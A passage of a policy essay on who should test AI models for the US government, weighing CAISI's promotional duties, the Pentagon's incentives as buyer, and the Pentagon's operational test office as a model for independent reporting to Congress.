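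CAISI has other duties that may affect its testing. It is the companies' main contact in the government and is supposed to help them improve their products. According to NIST, it is also supposed to give officials a clear view of international competition in AI.

Helping a developer fix a fault is compatible with testing, and is one of the main reasons to test early. Promoting American AI is harder to reconcile with testing it. NIST has promised that CAISI will advocate for US interests in international discussions, and the Commerce Secretary used CAISI's first DeepSeek report to declare American AI dominant. If CAISI found that an American model had much weaker safeguards than a Chinese rival, the Commerce Department would have a commercial reason to keep the finding quiet.

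CAISI's recent detailed reports all cover Chinese models. A wish to promote American models may have influenced that choice, but Chinese models are also the ones CAISI can test without a developer's permission, and it reported on American models in 2024. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI score.

Congress has separated promotion from safety before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974 and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1996, after a fatal airliner crash, Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation. The first agency could shut down reactors and the second could ground aircraft. CAISI has no such power, so its conflict of interest is less dangerous. But publication is one of its few means of influence, and the White House has reportedly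 stopped it from publishing.

### The buyer as a tester

Defenders of the present arrangement argue that a buyer has the strongest reason to find faults. If a model misreads an intelligence report, soldiers may die and commanders will have to explain why. A civilian evaluator who misses the same mistake suffers much less. The Pentagon can also refuse to pay and can test a product with its own data. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the company a top secret facility clearance.

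This is a good argument about faults that hurt the buyer, but it hardly applies to harm to other people. A general has no special reason to worry that the public version of a model will help a poisoner. The buyer may even regard a safeguard as a defect. The Pentagon's main complaint about Claude was that its maker would not permit enough, and the appeals court cited the model's refusals against it. A tester checking for misuse might have counted some of those refusals in its favor.

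The argument also treats the Pentagon as a single buyer. Soldiers bear the consequences of a bad model, but under the strategy, the officials who choose it measure their success partly by how quickly they deploy it. CDAO staff who delay a model for two months to investigate a fault would miss the 30-day target, and their superiors would see the delay in a monthly report. This pressure supports the case of critics of military AI who want civilian testers kept apart from defense, although separating them would not change CDAO's incentives.

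### The operational test office as a precedent

Defenders can reply that governments often separate testers from users within a single department. One American example is the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office does not buy or operate weapons and so gains nothing when one passes. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the law lets the director report to the secretary without going through the officials who run weapons programs. The director also sends Congress an annual report and must provide an unclassified version, so a secretary can disagree with a finding but would struggle to hide it.

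The F-35 fighter shows that a test office can make a weapon's faults public without preventing its purchase. The Pentagon had planned to approve full production in 2019, but it did not finish the required operational tests until 2023 and gave its approval in March 2024. The test office's annual reports told Congress and the public about the delays and the aircraft's problems. But by the time of approval, the manufacturer had delivered more than 900 aircraft under contracts meant for limited early production.

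The office's funding is much less secure. Since Hegseth's cuts of May 2025, a director who is free to criticize a program may have too few people to examine it. The precedent supports the claim that a department can contain an honest tester, but it also shows that the department can cut the tester's staff when it likes.

The protection does not yet clearly cover frontier models. Congress left the director off the membership list for the Pentagon's new model assessment team, and most of the laws that give the office its influence concern major programs, not software that changes every few months. CAISI has even less protection, because no law requires its director to report to Congress.

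Congress could give CAISI or NSA's model testers a similar duty to report. The duty would work even for secret results, because the armed services and intelligence committees can read classified reports. The White House could still keep a finding from the public, but not lawfully from Congress. To protect the testers' budget, Congress would also have to set a minimum staff in law. It had not done this for the operational test office when Hegseth cut that office.
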